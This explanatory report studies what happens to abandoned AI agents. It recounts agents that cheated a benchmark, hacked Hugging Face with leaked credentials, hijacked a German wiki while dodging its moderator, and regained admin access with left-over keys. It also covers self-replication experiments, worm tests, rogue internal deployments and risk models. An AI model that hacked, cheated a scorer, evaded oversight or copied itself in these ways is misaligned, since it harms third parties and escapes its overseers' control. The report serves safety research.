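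About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate through a shared service for installing software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. METR is a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The times in its report give a rough schedule, measured from when the first agents in the data started running.

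| Time since start | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 hours | Some agents are leaving each other messages |
| 26 hours | An agent sets up the main message board |
| 61 hours | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and shares them |
| 80 hours | An agent gets a Hugging Face server to reveal private files |
| 91 hours | An agent runs its own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
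| 100 hours | Many of the agents stop at once, for unknown reasons |

Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face a day later.

These agents had an operator and were working on tasks that OpenAI had set. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible, and the agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says the agents had a universal cheat within four hours. But they wrongly expected an automated scorer to check how they had found each answer, so they spent days trying to fool it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

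The agents also passed work on to each other. When a new agent joined the message board with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget, the founder sent the newcomer its notes. The newcomer went on to direct hundreds of other agents. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the founder's own budget was running down. A project can therefore continue after the agent that began it runs out of computing budget, as long as another agent takes it up. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system.

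Having an operator made only a limited difference. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using an earlier message board in May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' messages, and they decided the test could continue. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline, replaced it with a clean copy and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

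The attack is still a poor guide to what a single abandoned agent could do. According to METR, about 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. METR also thinks the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent could not have reached alone. METR relied heavily on AI to read the agents' records, however, and caught that AI making mistakes. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity. An agent that uses a hosted model keeps such safeguards after its operator disappears, but one that runs a downloaded model may have none.

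Two incidents from May are a closer comparison. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete from files on Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access. It tried and failed to break through the software service to reach the files. Five days later, another agent couldn't find a database file it needed, so it searched Hugging Face for the file with a stranger's exposed credential. Neither agent had been told to hack anything, and each ran into a problem that an attentive operator could have solved in a minute.

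Abandoned agents will run into many such problems, because logins expire and data feeds change with nobody there to fix them. If the price-watching agent's data feed required a new password, the agent might log an error and wait, or it might look for somebody else's password, perhaps within hours. The timing of an unsanctioned act probably depends more on when something breaks than on how long the agent has been alone.

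### The German wiki

In a separate case, agents themselves took over a mostly abandoned website. From May to July 2026, they used DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, as a message board. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that the site was 25 years old and had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. A human moderator still removed spam.

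These agents were allowed to read the web, but apparently not to post on most of it. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that DseWiki's software is so old that opening a suitable link can change a page, so an agent with read-only access could edit pages there. The agents seem to have had timed research tasks, and they left each other answers to save time.

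Willison's timeline begins on 11 May with test links on another wiki. The first posts on DseWiki followed on 24 May, and the moderator began cleaning up on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. They noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. The activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down, but it resumed briefly on 1 and 2 July.

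Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents posted a total of 18,000 messages under 3,700 names they had given themselves. It isn't clear how so many agents chose the same obscure site. Willison suggests that training may have taught later agents where to look. If so, they could return to a neglected resource without searching for it.

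Outside researchers discovered the incident only in late August, two months after it ended. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter list the evidence that pointed to OpenAI. About half of the agents had chosen names that suggested a link to the company, much of the traffic came from a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly afterwards. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident.

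Agents were also active on sites other than the wiki. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents trading more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites to solve a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. Much of this is unconfirmed, and the volunteers haven't linked most of the sites to any company. Nothing suggests that abandoned agents were responsible, but an outsider who can see only the posts would have trouble telling whether an agent had been abandoned.

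### Copying itself to new machines

To keep running, an agent has to keep paying for its machine or get machines another way. Two laboratory studies from 2026 show that agents can get machines by breaking into them.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a worm, a program that copies itself between machines, on an isolated network of 33 machines. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. It ran an open-weight model on processors it had captured, so no AI company could have stopped it by closing an account. But the researchers had filled the network with common security flaws and built the worm to spread.

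*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent could break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. The paper comes from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities. Some models often refused the task, so the success rate depends on whether refusals count as failures.

| Model running the agent | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
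|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 27% |

In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next server. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened after the first prompt. In the main tests, longer chains succeeded less often. Excluding refusals, the larger Qwen model's success rate fell from 19% at the first server to 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

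The servers were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw, no defences, and a password stored where real websites rarely keep one. The researchers also told the agent where its target was and instructed it to make the copy. An agent acting alone would have to find vulnerable servers with processors powerful enough to run a model, and Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. But the newest model they tested dates from spring 2026, and current models would probably do better.

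The price-watching agent couldn't copy its model, because only Anthropic and its hosting partners hold Claude Fable 5.2. The Claude and GPT agents in the Palisade study couldn't copy theirs either and installed a Qwen model instead. The price-watching agent could more easily copy its instructions, memory and keys to a second server and keep using the same Anthropic account. The second copy would keep running if the first host shut the agent down, but Anthropic could still stop both copies by closing the account.

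### Staying ahead of removal

Qu and colleagues give a condition for a line of copies to persist:

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

The first term is the rate at which new working copies appear, and the second is the rate at which people remove them. Suppose that each copy makes s new copies a day on average, and that each copy has a hazard rate of r per day of being shut down. Starting from one copy, the expected number after t days is

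exp((s − r) × t)

The number of copies grows if the copying rate, s, is larger than the removal rate, r, and shrinks if it is smaller. Even when s is larger, a line that starts with a single copy can die out by chance before it grows. In the simplest model, the probability of this is r ÷ s, so if copies appear twice as fast as people remove them, the line has a 50% chance of dying out.

Air and colleagues report that each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. If companies remove a copy as soon as they detect it, a rough estimate of the removal rate r is 0.07 per day. An agent that succeeds a third of the time would need to find a suitable server about every five days to replace copies as fast as companies remove them. At the 6% success rate from the third server in the chain, it would need to find more than one a day.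 A spreading program would also attract more attention than an ordinary intruder, so r would probably rise as the copies multiplied.

An agent that rents its machines, however, must pay for each copy it runs. The price-watching agent's $900 pays for one agent for 60 days or two for 30. Extra copies use up the money faster unless they earn enough to cover their own rent.

The condition also assumes that people remove copies one at a time. On DseWiki, the agents made 13,000 edits in a week, far more than one moderator could undo, so by this measure they were ahead. But all the agents seem to have depended on OpenAI's computers, and nearly all of the posting ended when OpenAI apparently shut them off. Copies that share a model provider, a payment account or a security flaw can all disappear at once, however quickly they multiply.

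### Unauthorised agents inside AI companies

METR has also studied whether agents could keep themselves running inside the companies that build them. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the study, which covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR concluded that these companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a priority.

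According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), "small" here means enough computing power to run about one copy of an existing model. METR's tester at Anthropic estimated that within days, or at most weeks, the company would catch a model taking serious rogue action. The agents METR studied made obvious mistakes when they tried to stay hidden, such as disguising commands in ways that made them more conspicuous.

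METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so the finding may already be out of date. But the events of July fit it fairly well. OpenAI's agents continued unauthorised activity for more than a week while the company treated the warning signs as routine. After OpenAI recognised the problem on 20 July, it took three days to shut down all the work it knew of that used models from the main model's family. On 29 July it found another version, which was little used.

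An abandoned agent has far less computing power within reach than an agent inside an AI company, and it can't borrow an employee's access to get more. But the second half of METR's finding depends on a company that investigates and wants the agent gone, and nobody looks for an abandoned agent until it harms someone. An abandoned agent usually stops because a bill goes unpaid. If it could pay its bills, it would remove that limit without having to hide from anyone.

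### Whether it would have a reason

An agent that can copy itself doesn't necessarily try to. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that models' success in its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but saw no model attempt to replicate spontaneously. METR found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

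The Hugging Face agents didn't show much interest in their own survival either, though they were very persistent about the task. Some took part in experiments that risked their own tasks so that the others could learn about the scorer, and several crashed or ended their own runs as a result.

An open-ended goal could change this. An agent told to send an alert when a price falls below $50 is finished once it sends the alert. An agent told to earn as much money as possible never finishes, and it can't earn anything after it stops running. Air and colleagues point to a long-standing argument that, for this reason, agents with long-term goals will tend to protect themselves and gather resources even if nobody asks them to.

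Some experimental evidence supports the argument. Air and colleagues cite *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a group of servers. But an agent that tries to earn money may not be able to. 80,000 Hours reports that Claude Opus 4.7, given $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as it could, made nothing in any of four runs.

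Qu and colleagues expect people to launch self-sustaining agents deliberately, for profit or as open-ended experiments. Such an agent could keep running after its operator lost interest or disappeared. It would be acting independently in the strong sense without doing anything unsanctioned, because a human had asked it to keep itself running. This is probably the most likely way for an abandoned agent to become self-sustaining, since the operator can supply the goal, the wallet and the tools for renting servers before leaving.

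An agent might also drift away from its instructions with nobody to correct it. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent's changes to its own memory or strategy can break things that used to work. If the price-watching agent had a 1% chance each day of saving a seriously mistaken rule to its memory, it would have about a 26% chance of doing so within 30 days. Most such mistakes would make it a worse trader, and there is no particular reason they would make it try to survive. That could be different for agents that already copy themselves, because a change that led to more copying would spread through the copies.

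Most abandoned agents probably have no motive to act on their own. A dormant agent does nothing until something starts it, and many active ones work through a checklist and stop. The agents in *Agents of Chaos*, for example, rarely pursued a goal unprompted.

The price-watching agent's instructions cover watching prices and trading, but not paying its bills. It still has $2,000 in its wallet when its model credit runs out. An agent told to keep itself running might have tried to spend some of that on more credit, but this one will most likely keep trading until it loses access to the model.

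## Which comes first: capture, shutdown or independent action?

An abandoned agent might stop running, an outsider might capture it, or it might start paying its own bills. Its fate depends largely on which happens first, so it helps to compare how often each event tends to happen.

### A race with three outcomes

Suppose each event has a constant hazard rate, so that an agent still in the race faces the same chance of it every day:

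- c is the rate of capture, in any form.
- s is the rate of stopping, whether the agent runs out of money, loses a login or model it needs, or a company shuts it down.
- i is the rate of becoming independent in the strong sense, meaning self-sustaining.

When the rates are small, the chance that something happens on a given day is about c + s + i. If something does happen, the chance that it is independence is i's share of that total:

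chance that independence comes first = i ÷ (i + c + s)

The rates are constant, so this share is the same every day and is also the overall chance that independent action comes first. The chance that capture comes first is c ÷ (i + c + s), and the chance that stopping comes first is s ÷ (i + c + s). The average wait for the first event is 1 ÷ (i + c + s) days.

Medical statisticians use the same rule for patients who could die of several causes. *Understanding competing risks* (Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues, 2011) describes it in two steps. The sum of the hazards determines when an event happens, and their relative sizes determine which event it is.

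Nobody has measured these rates for abandoned agents. The rates below are invented to show how the answer differs between three types of agent. All three have i = 1/365 a day, so they would become independent after a year on average if nothing else happened first.

The exposed agent has either an open control panel or a mailbox and a model that often follows strangers' instructions. The resistant agent keeps its keys sealed and reads little that outsiders can write. The self-funding agent is as hard to capture as the resistant one, and its income pays its bills through arrangements its operator left behind. It doesn't count as independent until it can also renew a login or replace a host on its own.

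| Agent | c | s | Capture first | Stopping first | Independence first | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 1/30 | 1/90 | 71% | 24% | 6% | 21 days |
| Resistant | 1/3000 | 1/90 | 2% | 78% | 19% | 71 days |
| Self-funding | 1/3000 | 1/3000 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 294 days |

An agent protected from capture usually stops instead, but its chance of becoming independent also rises from 6% to 19%, even though it is no more capable than before. Allignol and colleagues describe a similar pitfall in drug trials, where a treatment can lower the hazard of one event yet make that event more likely because it lowers the competing hazard by more. If the changes that made the agent resistant also halved the hazard of independence, i, its chance of becoming independent would be 11%, still nearly twice that of the exposed agent.

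The value of i is the least certain of the three, and a year is probably too short for most agents, which have no reason to try to become independent. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, concluded that agents could not yet operate on their own for long periods or reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computing. But it found that the length of task agents could handle had doubled every seven months on average since 2019, and Air and colleagues were citing a doubling time of about four months by May. Models have improved since then, and some have copied themselves between machines in the laboratory, so i may be rising quickly. The table below shows the chance of independence if i is ten times lower or higher.

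| Agent | i = 1/3650 | i = 1/365 | i = 1/36.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 0.6% | 6% | 38% |
| Resistant | 2% | 19% | 71% |
| Self-funding | 29% | 80% | 98% |

The chance of independence is above 50% only when i is larger than c + s. For that to happen, the exposed agent would have to become independent within about 22 days on average.

### Why a few agents could matter most

Suppose 900 of every 1,000 abandoned agents are exposed and 100 are self-funding. At the original rates, about 52 of the exposed agents and 80 of the self-funding ones become independent. The self-funding agents, a tenth of the total, therefore make up about 60% of those that become independent.

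This selection effect gets stronger as independence gets rarer. If i were ten times lower, five or six exposed agents would become independent, compared with 29 self-funding ones, so self-funding agents would make up 84% of the independent ones. Their share also depends on how common they are to begin with. If only 10 agents in 1,000 were self-funding, they would make up about 12% of the independent ones. That may be closer to the situation today, since few agents seem to have both sealed keys and a steady income.

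About 47 of the 1,000 agents would become independent in the first month, and about 40 of those would be exposed agents, simply because there are so many of them at the start. Most of the self-funding agents that became independent would do so over the following year or two, so the earliest cases would give a misleading picture of which agents become independent.

Vaupel and Yashin (1985) explain in *Heterogeneity's Ruses* how this kind of sorting, which also happens with expired domains, can mislead people who see only the group. The group's hazard rate falls towards that of its lowest-risk members, even if nobody's own risk has changed. One of their examples is released prisoners, whose reoffending rate falls over time. Each prisoner may be reforming gradually, or those who were always likely to reoffend may have done so early.

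Among the 1,000 agents, the daily chance of capture would fall from 3% at the start to about 0.5% after 90 days. By then, 85% of the agents that had not yet been captured, been shut down or acted independently would be self-funding. A researcher who surveyed agents three months after their operators left would find them hard to capture, and would miss most of those that outsiders had already captured.

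Qu and colleagues argue that self-sustaining agents could matter even if they are rare, as early malware did, because they would be hard to shut down and could copy themselves. The selection effect strengthens their argument, because if hardly any abandoned agents become independent, the ones that do will mostly be those hardest to capture or stop.

### Where constant rates mislead

Agents often stop on a roughly fixed date. If the price-watching agent's $900 is all in one account, the money won't run out on day 5, but without any income it will run out on day 60. If the agent is exposed and this fixed date replaces s, the agent has an 82% chance of capture, a 7% chance of independence and an 11% chance of reaching day 60 with neither.

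A constant rate would also leave out the long wait before the agent's domain name becomes free, on about day 280. Lauinger and colleagues expected 20% of .com names to change hands within 300 days of expiring, which averages 0.07% a day. Applying that rate from the day the operator disappears would give a 4% chance that someone takes the name by day 60, when the real chance is zero. Even after expiry, only 0.1% of names changed hands in the first 40 days.

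Many abandoned assets also never attract anyone's interest, and an average capture rate doesn't show this. Suppose outsiders never find half of a group of agents and capture the other half at a rate of 1/15 a day. The average rate at the start is still 1/30 a day. But if the agents' other rates match the exposed agent's, capture comes first for only 41% of the group, compared with 71% if every agent faced the average rate. Independence comes first for 12% instead of 6%. Vaupel and Yashin discuss models in which part of a group is immune as a possible explanation for why divorce rates rise and then fall with the length of a marriage.

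Capture may keep an agent running long after its own money would have run out, because a captor who wants its work has to pay its bills. During that time, the agent could still do something the captor didn't want. Shutdown isn't always final either, because anyone can restart a frozen blockchain agent by adding funds. Hu and Fangting expect some ownerless agents to attract defenders, as feral horses do in the United States. These defenders might fund an agent without wanting to control it.

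An agent can also be captured after it becomes independent. If c stayed at 1/30 a day for the 52 newly independent exposed agents, outsiders would capture half of them within three weeks. About 71 of the 80 self-funding agents would still be free after a year, leaving aside any that stopped. An independent agent might lower its risk of capture by changing its passwords or updating its software.

An agent may commit an unsanctioned act before any of these events, and any of them can still follow. If agents committed their first such act at an invented rate of 1/30 a day, 41% of exposed agents and 91% of self-funding ones would do so before any of these events. In practice, such acts would probably cluster around the days when something breaks.

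The rates may also be linked, because the money that pays an agent's bills also attracts thieves. Each agent has only one first event, so nobody can observe what a captured agent would have done had it not been captured. Allignol and colleagues point out that this kind of dependence can't, in general, be detected from data on first events. If thieves mostly capture the richest agents, preventing capture could produce more independent agents than the formula predicts.

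Finally, an agent's chances may depend on how many others there are. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of agents that work together to add members, for example by using stolen keys, breaking into computers or recruiting agents that are already running. Their chance of success, p(N), rises with the number of agents, N. The population grows when

κ × p(N) > μ

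where κ is the average number of agents added per existing member after a success, and μ is the share of members that drop out during each attempt. In one example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but needs to succeed 20% of the time to replace its losses, so it shrinks. A group of more than about 463 identical agents would grow.

Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy model and don't claim that any real population is near such a threshold. They also assume that members of a large group are no more likely to drop out than members of a small one, though a large group would probably be easier to notice. If the model is roughly right, an abandoned agent that is harmless alone could still help a large group grow. Recruiting it would count as capture by other AI agents, but a human might not be in control afterwards.

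### Does capture usually win?

Capture may well come first for any agent that is easy to find. Enterprise Security Tech reports that the security company Bitsight put a decoy on OpenClaw's default network port and received the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection. More skilled ones ignored the AI and attacked the software that controls it, trying to bypass the login and run their own commands. Their requests matched real functions in OpenClaw's code, so they had evidently studied it.

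*OllamaDrama* (2026) describes four decoys that imitated servers running open-weight models. Between 29 June and 20 September 2026, the decoys logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses, or about 870 a day for each decoy. Most of these interactions may be harmless, but if one in 26,000 led to a capture, c would be about 1/30 a day. The exposed agent's rate may be too low for a server this visible.

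Capture can also take just one successful attempt, while independence probably takes several steps. Suppose an agent has to find an income, buy its own model credit and move to a new host, and each step takes a third of a year on average. The average total is still a year, but the exposed agent now has to finish all three steps before anyone captures it or it stops. It has a 16% chance of finishing each step in time and a 0.4% chance of finishing all three, compared with 6% when independence was a single event.

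The best counterargument is that most abandoned agents aren't like the decoys. Researchers put decoys where attackers will look, but the price-watching agent may have no open port and no sign that its operator has gone. Most expired domains go unclaimed for at least 300 days, some leaked keys work for years, and many agents hold too little to be worth the effort of finding them. An agent like that will probably run out of money before anyone captures it.

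The agents that last longest may also be the hardest to capture, because some of them keep their keys sealed. A self-funding agent with a low capture rate (c) has more time to become independent. Requiring three steps for independence instead of one would reduce its chance of getting there only from 80% to 79%.

Agents that are both easy to reach and worth robbing are therefore probably captured before they stop running or act independently. Abandoned agents in general seem more likely to stop running before either of the other outcomes.

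### Measuring the rates

To measure c, researchers could set up decoy agents with small wallets, working mailboxes and no operator, and record how long an outsider takes to steal something or get an agent to follow an instruction. *OllamaDrama* is a start, but its decoys imitate model servers rather than agents, and interacting with a decoy isn't the same as capturing it. The new decoys should range from wide open to nearly invisible, because researchers could learn little about agents that nobody finds from an average over the open ones.

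Some decoys would stop before anyone captured them. The survival analysis by Lauinger and colleagues treats unclaimed domains as unfinished cases because someone might still register them later, but an agent that has stopped for good usually can't be captured. Treating every agent that had stopped or become independent as unfinished would put the exposed agent's chance of capture within 90 days at 95%, when the correct figure is 70%. Allignol and colleagues recommend analysing every hazard together and describe a method for this, the Aalen–Johansen estimator.

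Cloud hosts and model providers already have much of the data needed. They could compare the date an operator last logged in with the date the agent last ran, and record whether it stopped because of an unpaid bill, an expired key or a deliberate shutdown. Crawley and Tanaka also want to know how quickly companies shut down agents that run without authorisation.

No documented case exists from which to estimate i, but a test could set an upper limit on it even if no agent became independent. If researchers watched agents for n agent-days and none became independent, they could be 95% confident that i was below about 3 ÷ n. Ruling out a rate of 1/365 would take about 1,095 agent-days, or 37 agents for 30 days. The agents would need money and the freedom to spend it on servers. The test should include self-funding agents, because the selection effect makes them especially important.

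A 30-day test may still be too short. Hu and Fangting expect unwatched agents to drift gradually from their original purpose towards whatever keeps them running. If they do, i rises as agents age, and the test could find no independent action even if many of the same agents would become independent in their third year.

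## Does capture turn a rogue-agent danger back into human misuse?

If the price-watching agent starts sending people fraudulent investment emails because fraud turned out to pay better than trading, it has gone rogue. If a thief told it to send them, it is a tool in an ordinary crime, and the police have somebody to look for. Capture probably comes first for agents that are easy to reach and worth robbing. That would be reassuring if capture always replaced the danger of a rogue agent with that of ordinary human misuse.

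The answer depends on how much control the captor gains and what happens afterwards. No court seems to have decided a case about a captured abandoned agent, so the arguments rest on definitions, thefts from agents still in use, and law written for animals and other property.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from widespread use across society. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that a thief directs is under someone's control, so the risk it poses belongs under malicious use.

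But most abandoned agents don't meet this definition of loss of control before capture either. Nobody directs the price-watching agent, but its host could switch it off in a minute. Only an agent that pays its own bills and can move between hosts would come close to meeting it. Capture therefore makes things worse in most cases, because it turns a neglected program into a misused one. If the agent is one of the rare self-sustaining ones, though, capture could restore human control that would otherwise be very hard to regain.

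*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes three degrees of loss of control, taken from earlier work. A "deviation" does little damage and is easy to interrupt. A "bounded" loss of control does serious damage but is still easy to interrupt, and a "strict" one does serious damage and is hard to interrupt. A captor who can switch the agent off might turn a strict loss of control into a bounded one, but could also turn a deviation into serious damage by using the agent for something worse.

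Other classifications depend on who wanted the harm. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) describes the usual one, which calls a bad outcome misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its creators didn't, and an accident if nobody in power wanted it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses similar categories, including one for mistakes, in which an AI system causes harm without realising it.

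A thief who emails the agent a hidden instruction fits two of these groups. The thief intends the harm, while the agent may handle the payment as routine, so the theft is both misuse and a mistake. Shah and colleagues expect such overlaps and recommend using the safeguards for each group involved. That is sensible here because some safeguards against misuse would miss a captor. For example, limiting a model's dangerous capabilities to vetted customers would not stop a captor who uses the account of an operator who has already been approved. Monitoring the account's activity would still help.

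Grace goes further and argues that some outcomes require both a misuser and a misaligned AI. In her example, Bob buys an AI system that makes his business thrive, although he suspects such systems will control everything within a few hundred years. The AI's strange goals eventually prevail, but only because people like Bob keep choosing it. Someone who captures a profitable agent and never asks how it makes its money would be in much the same position.

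The answer also depends on whose control matters. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as the developer's failure to reliably predict or steer the system. By that definition, a developer could lose control of an agent that a thief controls. Misuse can also lead to loss of control. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguished AI systems that undermine human control because somebody designed or instructed them to from those that do so without such instructions. A captor who ordered an agent to copy itself and resist shutdown would be misusing it at first, but might later be unable to stop it.

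### Why a human captor is easier to deal with

Most captors want money, which usually limits what they do. A thief who has emptied the price-watching agent's wallet has little reason to keep using the agent. Police, banks and cloud companies also have long experience with thieves. They can cancel stolen keys, trace payments and arrest people without a new theory of AI behaviour.

Identifying an agent's captor is sometimes enough to make them undo some of the harm. The attacker who robbed the Grok-linked wallet returned most of the money, apparently only after members of the cryptocurrency's community had identified him. The same pressure can't work on an agent acting alone, because it has no reputation to protect and can't go to prison.

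Criminal use of AI is also better documented than loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that criminal groups are using general-purpose AI in their operations. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could lead to loss of control, and rated the danger "weakly plausible", meaning that there is evidence for it but with serious limitations. They found only two studies of autonomous replication, and the results conflicted. Their review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it doesn't include the attack on Hugging Face or the newer self-replication tests. These strengthen the case for taking rogue agents seriously, but the evidence for criminal misuse is still stronger.

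The main difficulty is catching the captor. Qu and colleagues point out that legal liability deters people only if an identifiable owner stays accountable. They are discussing agents that outlast their developers, but the same is true of captors who hide behind stolen accounts. An abandoned agent may also have no owner to report the theft. The police are more likely to hear about it if the captor uses the agent to attack someone else.

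### Who sets the goal and who can stop the agent

The three forms of capture give the captor very different amounts of control. The table assumes that the agent runs on a rented server and uses a hosted model, as the price-watching agent does.

| Situation | Who sets the goal | Who can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No capture | The absent operator, through old instructions | The host or model provider |
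| Stripping | The absent operator, through old instructions | The host or model provider; the thief, by using up its credit |
| Steering | The captor, while the agent complies; otherwise the old instructions | The host or model provider; the captor, if the agent obeys an order to stop |
| Full takeover | The captor | The captor, the host or the model provider |

Only full takeover clearly turns the danger into human misuse, because the captor chooses the agent's goal and can shut the agent down. Stripping barely changes who controls the agent. If the agent ran a downloaded model on its operator's own computer, no host or model provider could stop it, and a captor with full control might be the only person who could.

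### How the danger can survive capture

Someone who strips the price-watching agent by emptying its wallet doesn't change its instructions, its model or its other passwords, so it can still do anything rogue that it could have done before. It may even be more likely to do so, because it now has a problem that nobody will fix, and OpenAI's agents broke rules when they couldn't reach files they needed. Stripping does make self-sustaining operation less likely, since the stolen $2,000 would have paid for 133 days of running, but it does little to prevent a single unsanctioned act.

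A steered agent may go back to its old goal. Like Ash, it may refuse some of its captor's orders, and it may forget the rest by the next session. The price-watching agent could send a thief's emails in the morning and return to trading in the afternoon. Several captors might also steer the same agent in turn, so that nobody is responsible for the combined result. Imperfect control usually won't matter much to the thief, who needs only one transfer. If an agent follows strangers' instructions, a defender could probably persuade it to stop, too.

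A trade-off may explain this. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) suggests that making an AI less agentic lowers the risk of misalignment but raises the risk of misuse, though it is about much more capable future systems. A system with few goals of its own has little reason to rebel, but it also can't deliberately resist a criminal. If the same is true of today's agents, the ones least likely to go rogue may be among the easiest to steer.

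A captor can also lose the agent or walk away from it, because criminals get arrested, lose their access keys or move on to other schemes. The PlugX malware kept spreading long after its controllers had gone. An agent lost or dropped this way would be abandoned a second time, possibly with a criminal's instructions in its memory.

Repeated abandonment would weaken the protection that capture seems to offer. With the invented rates used earlier, the exposed agent had a 6% chance of becoming independent before anyone captured it or it stopped. Suppose that a fraction *a* of captors leave the agent running with nobody in charge, that the rest keep it for good or shut it down, and that each new abandonment starts the race again at the same rates. Then:

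chance of ever becoming independent = i ÷ (i + s + (1 − a) × c)

Here i, s and c are the daily rates of independence, stopping and capture. If half of all captors leave the agent running, its chance of becoming independent rises to 9%. If all of them do, it rises to 20%, the same as if nobody tried to capture the agent. In practice, thieves usually leave an agent with less money than it had, which would make it stop sooner and lower its chance of independence.

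The captor may itself be an AI agent. Planted instructions have spread from agent to agent in laboratory tests, and OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki that nobody had told them to use. A person will often still be behind the captor. Someone built and launched even the largely unsupervised tool that Symantec caught with its decoy. But if the captor is an agent that has been abandoned or is acting without permission, capture leaves two agents that nobody controls.

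Finding people involved in the crime doesn't always settle whether it was human misuse either. Hu and Fangting discuss an agent that plans a crime and hires people through online job platforms, giving each a harmless-looking part. The police could identify every worker without finding anyone who knew the plan. In their fictional 2035, where a standard requires every agent to have a human owner, such an agent goes on to buy identity documents, invent an owner and inherit itself. Shah and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a misaligned AI system recruits a criminal to help it steal its own model. The criminal has bad intentions, but stopping that person would leave the misaligned system in place.

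Finally, capture can give an agent money and abilities it would otherwise lack. The price-watching agent would have stopped on day 31, when its model credit ran out. A captor might buy it more credit, connect it to a stronger model, and give it hacking tools and an open-ended instruction to make money. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for steady income may drift towards illegal work if that pays better, and a criminal captor would be unlikely to object.

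An agent that depends on its captor's money is still on a leash, because the captor can stop paying. How long the leash lasts depends on who holds the earnings. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements between a developer and an agent's copies, and a captor could choose among the same three:

- With a shared wallet, every copy pays into and draws from one fund. The captor can hold the copies back by withdrawing the money.
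- With two wallets, each copy keeps one for its own costs and passes on part of its surplus through the other. The captor gets an income but can no longer cut off the copies' funds.
- With independent wallets, each copy keeps everything it earns, and the captor has neither income nor control.

Qu and colleagues expect the first two to appear earlier because they pay the developer. Greedy captors have the same reason to prefer them. A captor who is more worried about the police might choose two wallets over one, since that leaves less contact to trace. That captor would still be a criminal misusing an agent, but might no longer be able to stop it.

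### Who answers for the harm

Qu and colleagues note that the law doesn't treat AI software as a legal actor, so responsibility normally falls on its developers, deployers or operators. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. If the price-watching agent harms somebody before anyone captures it, the victim would probably make a claim first against its operator, or the operator's estate.

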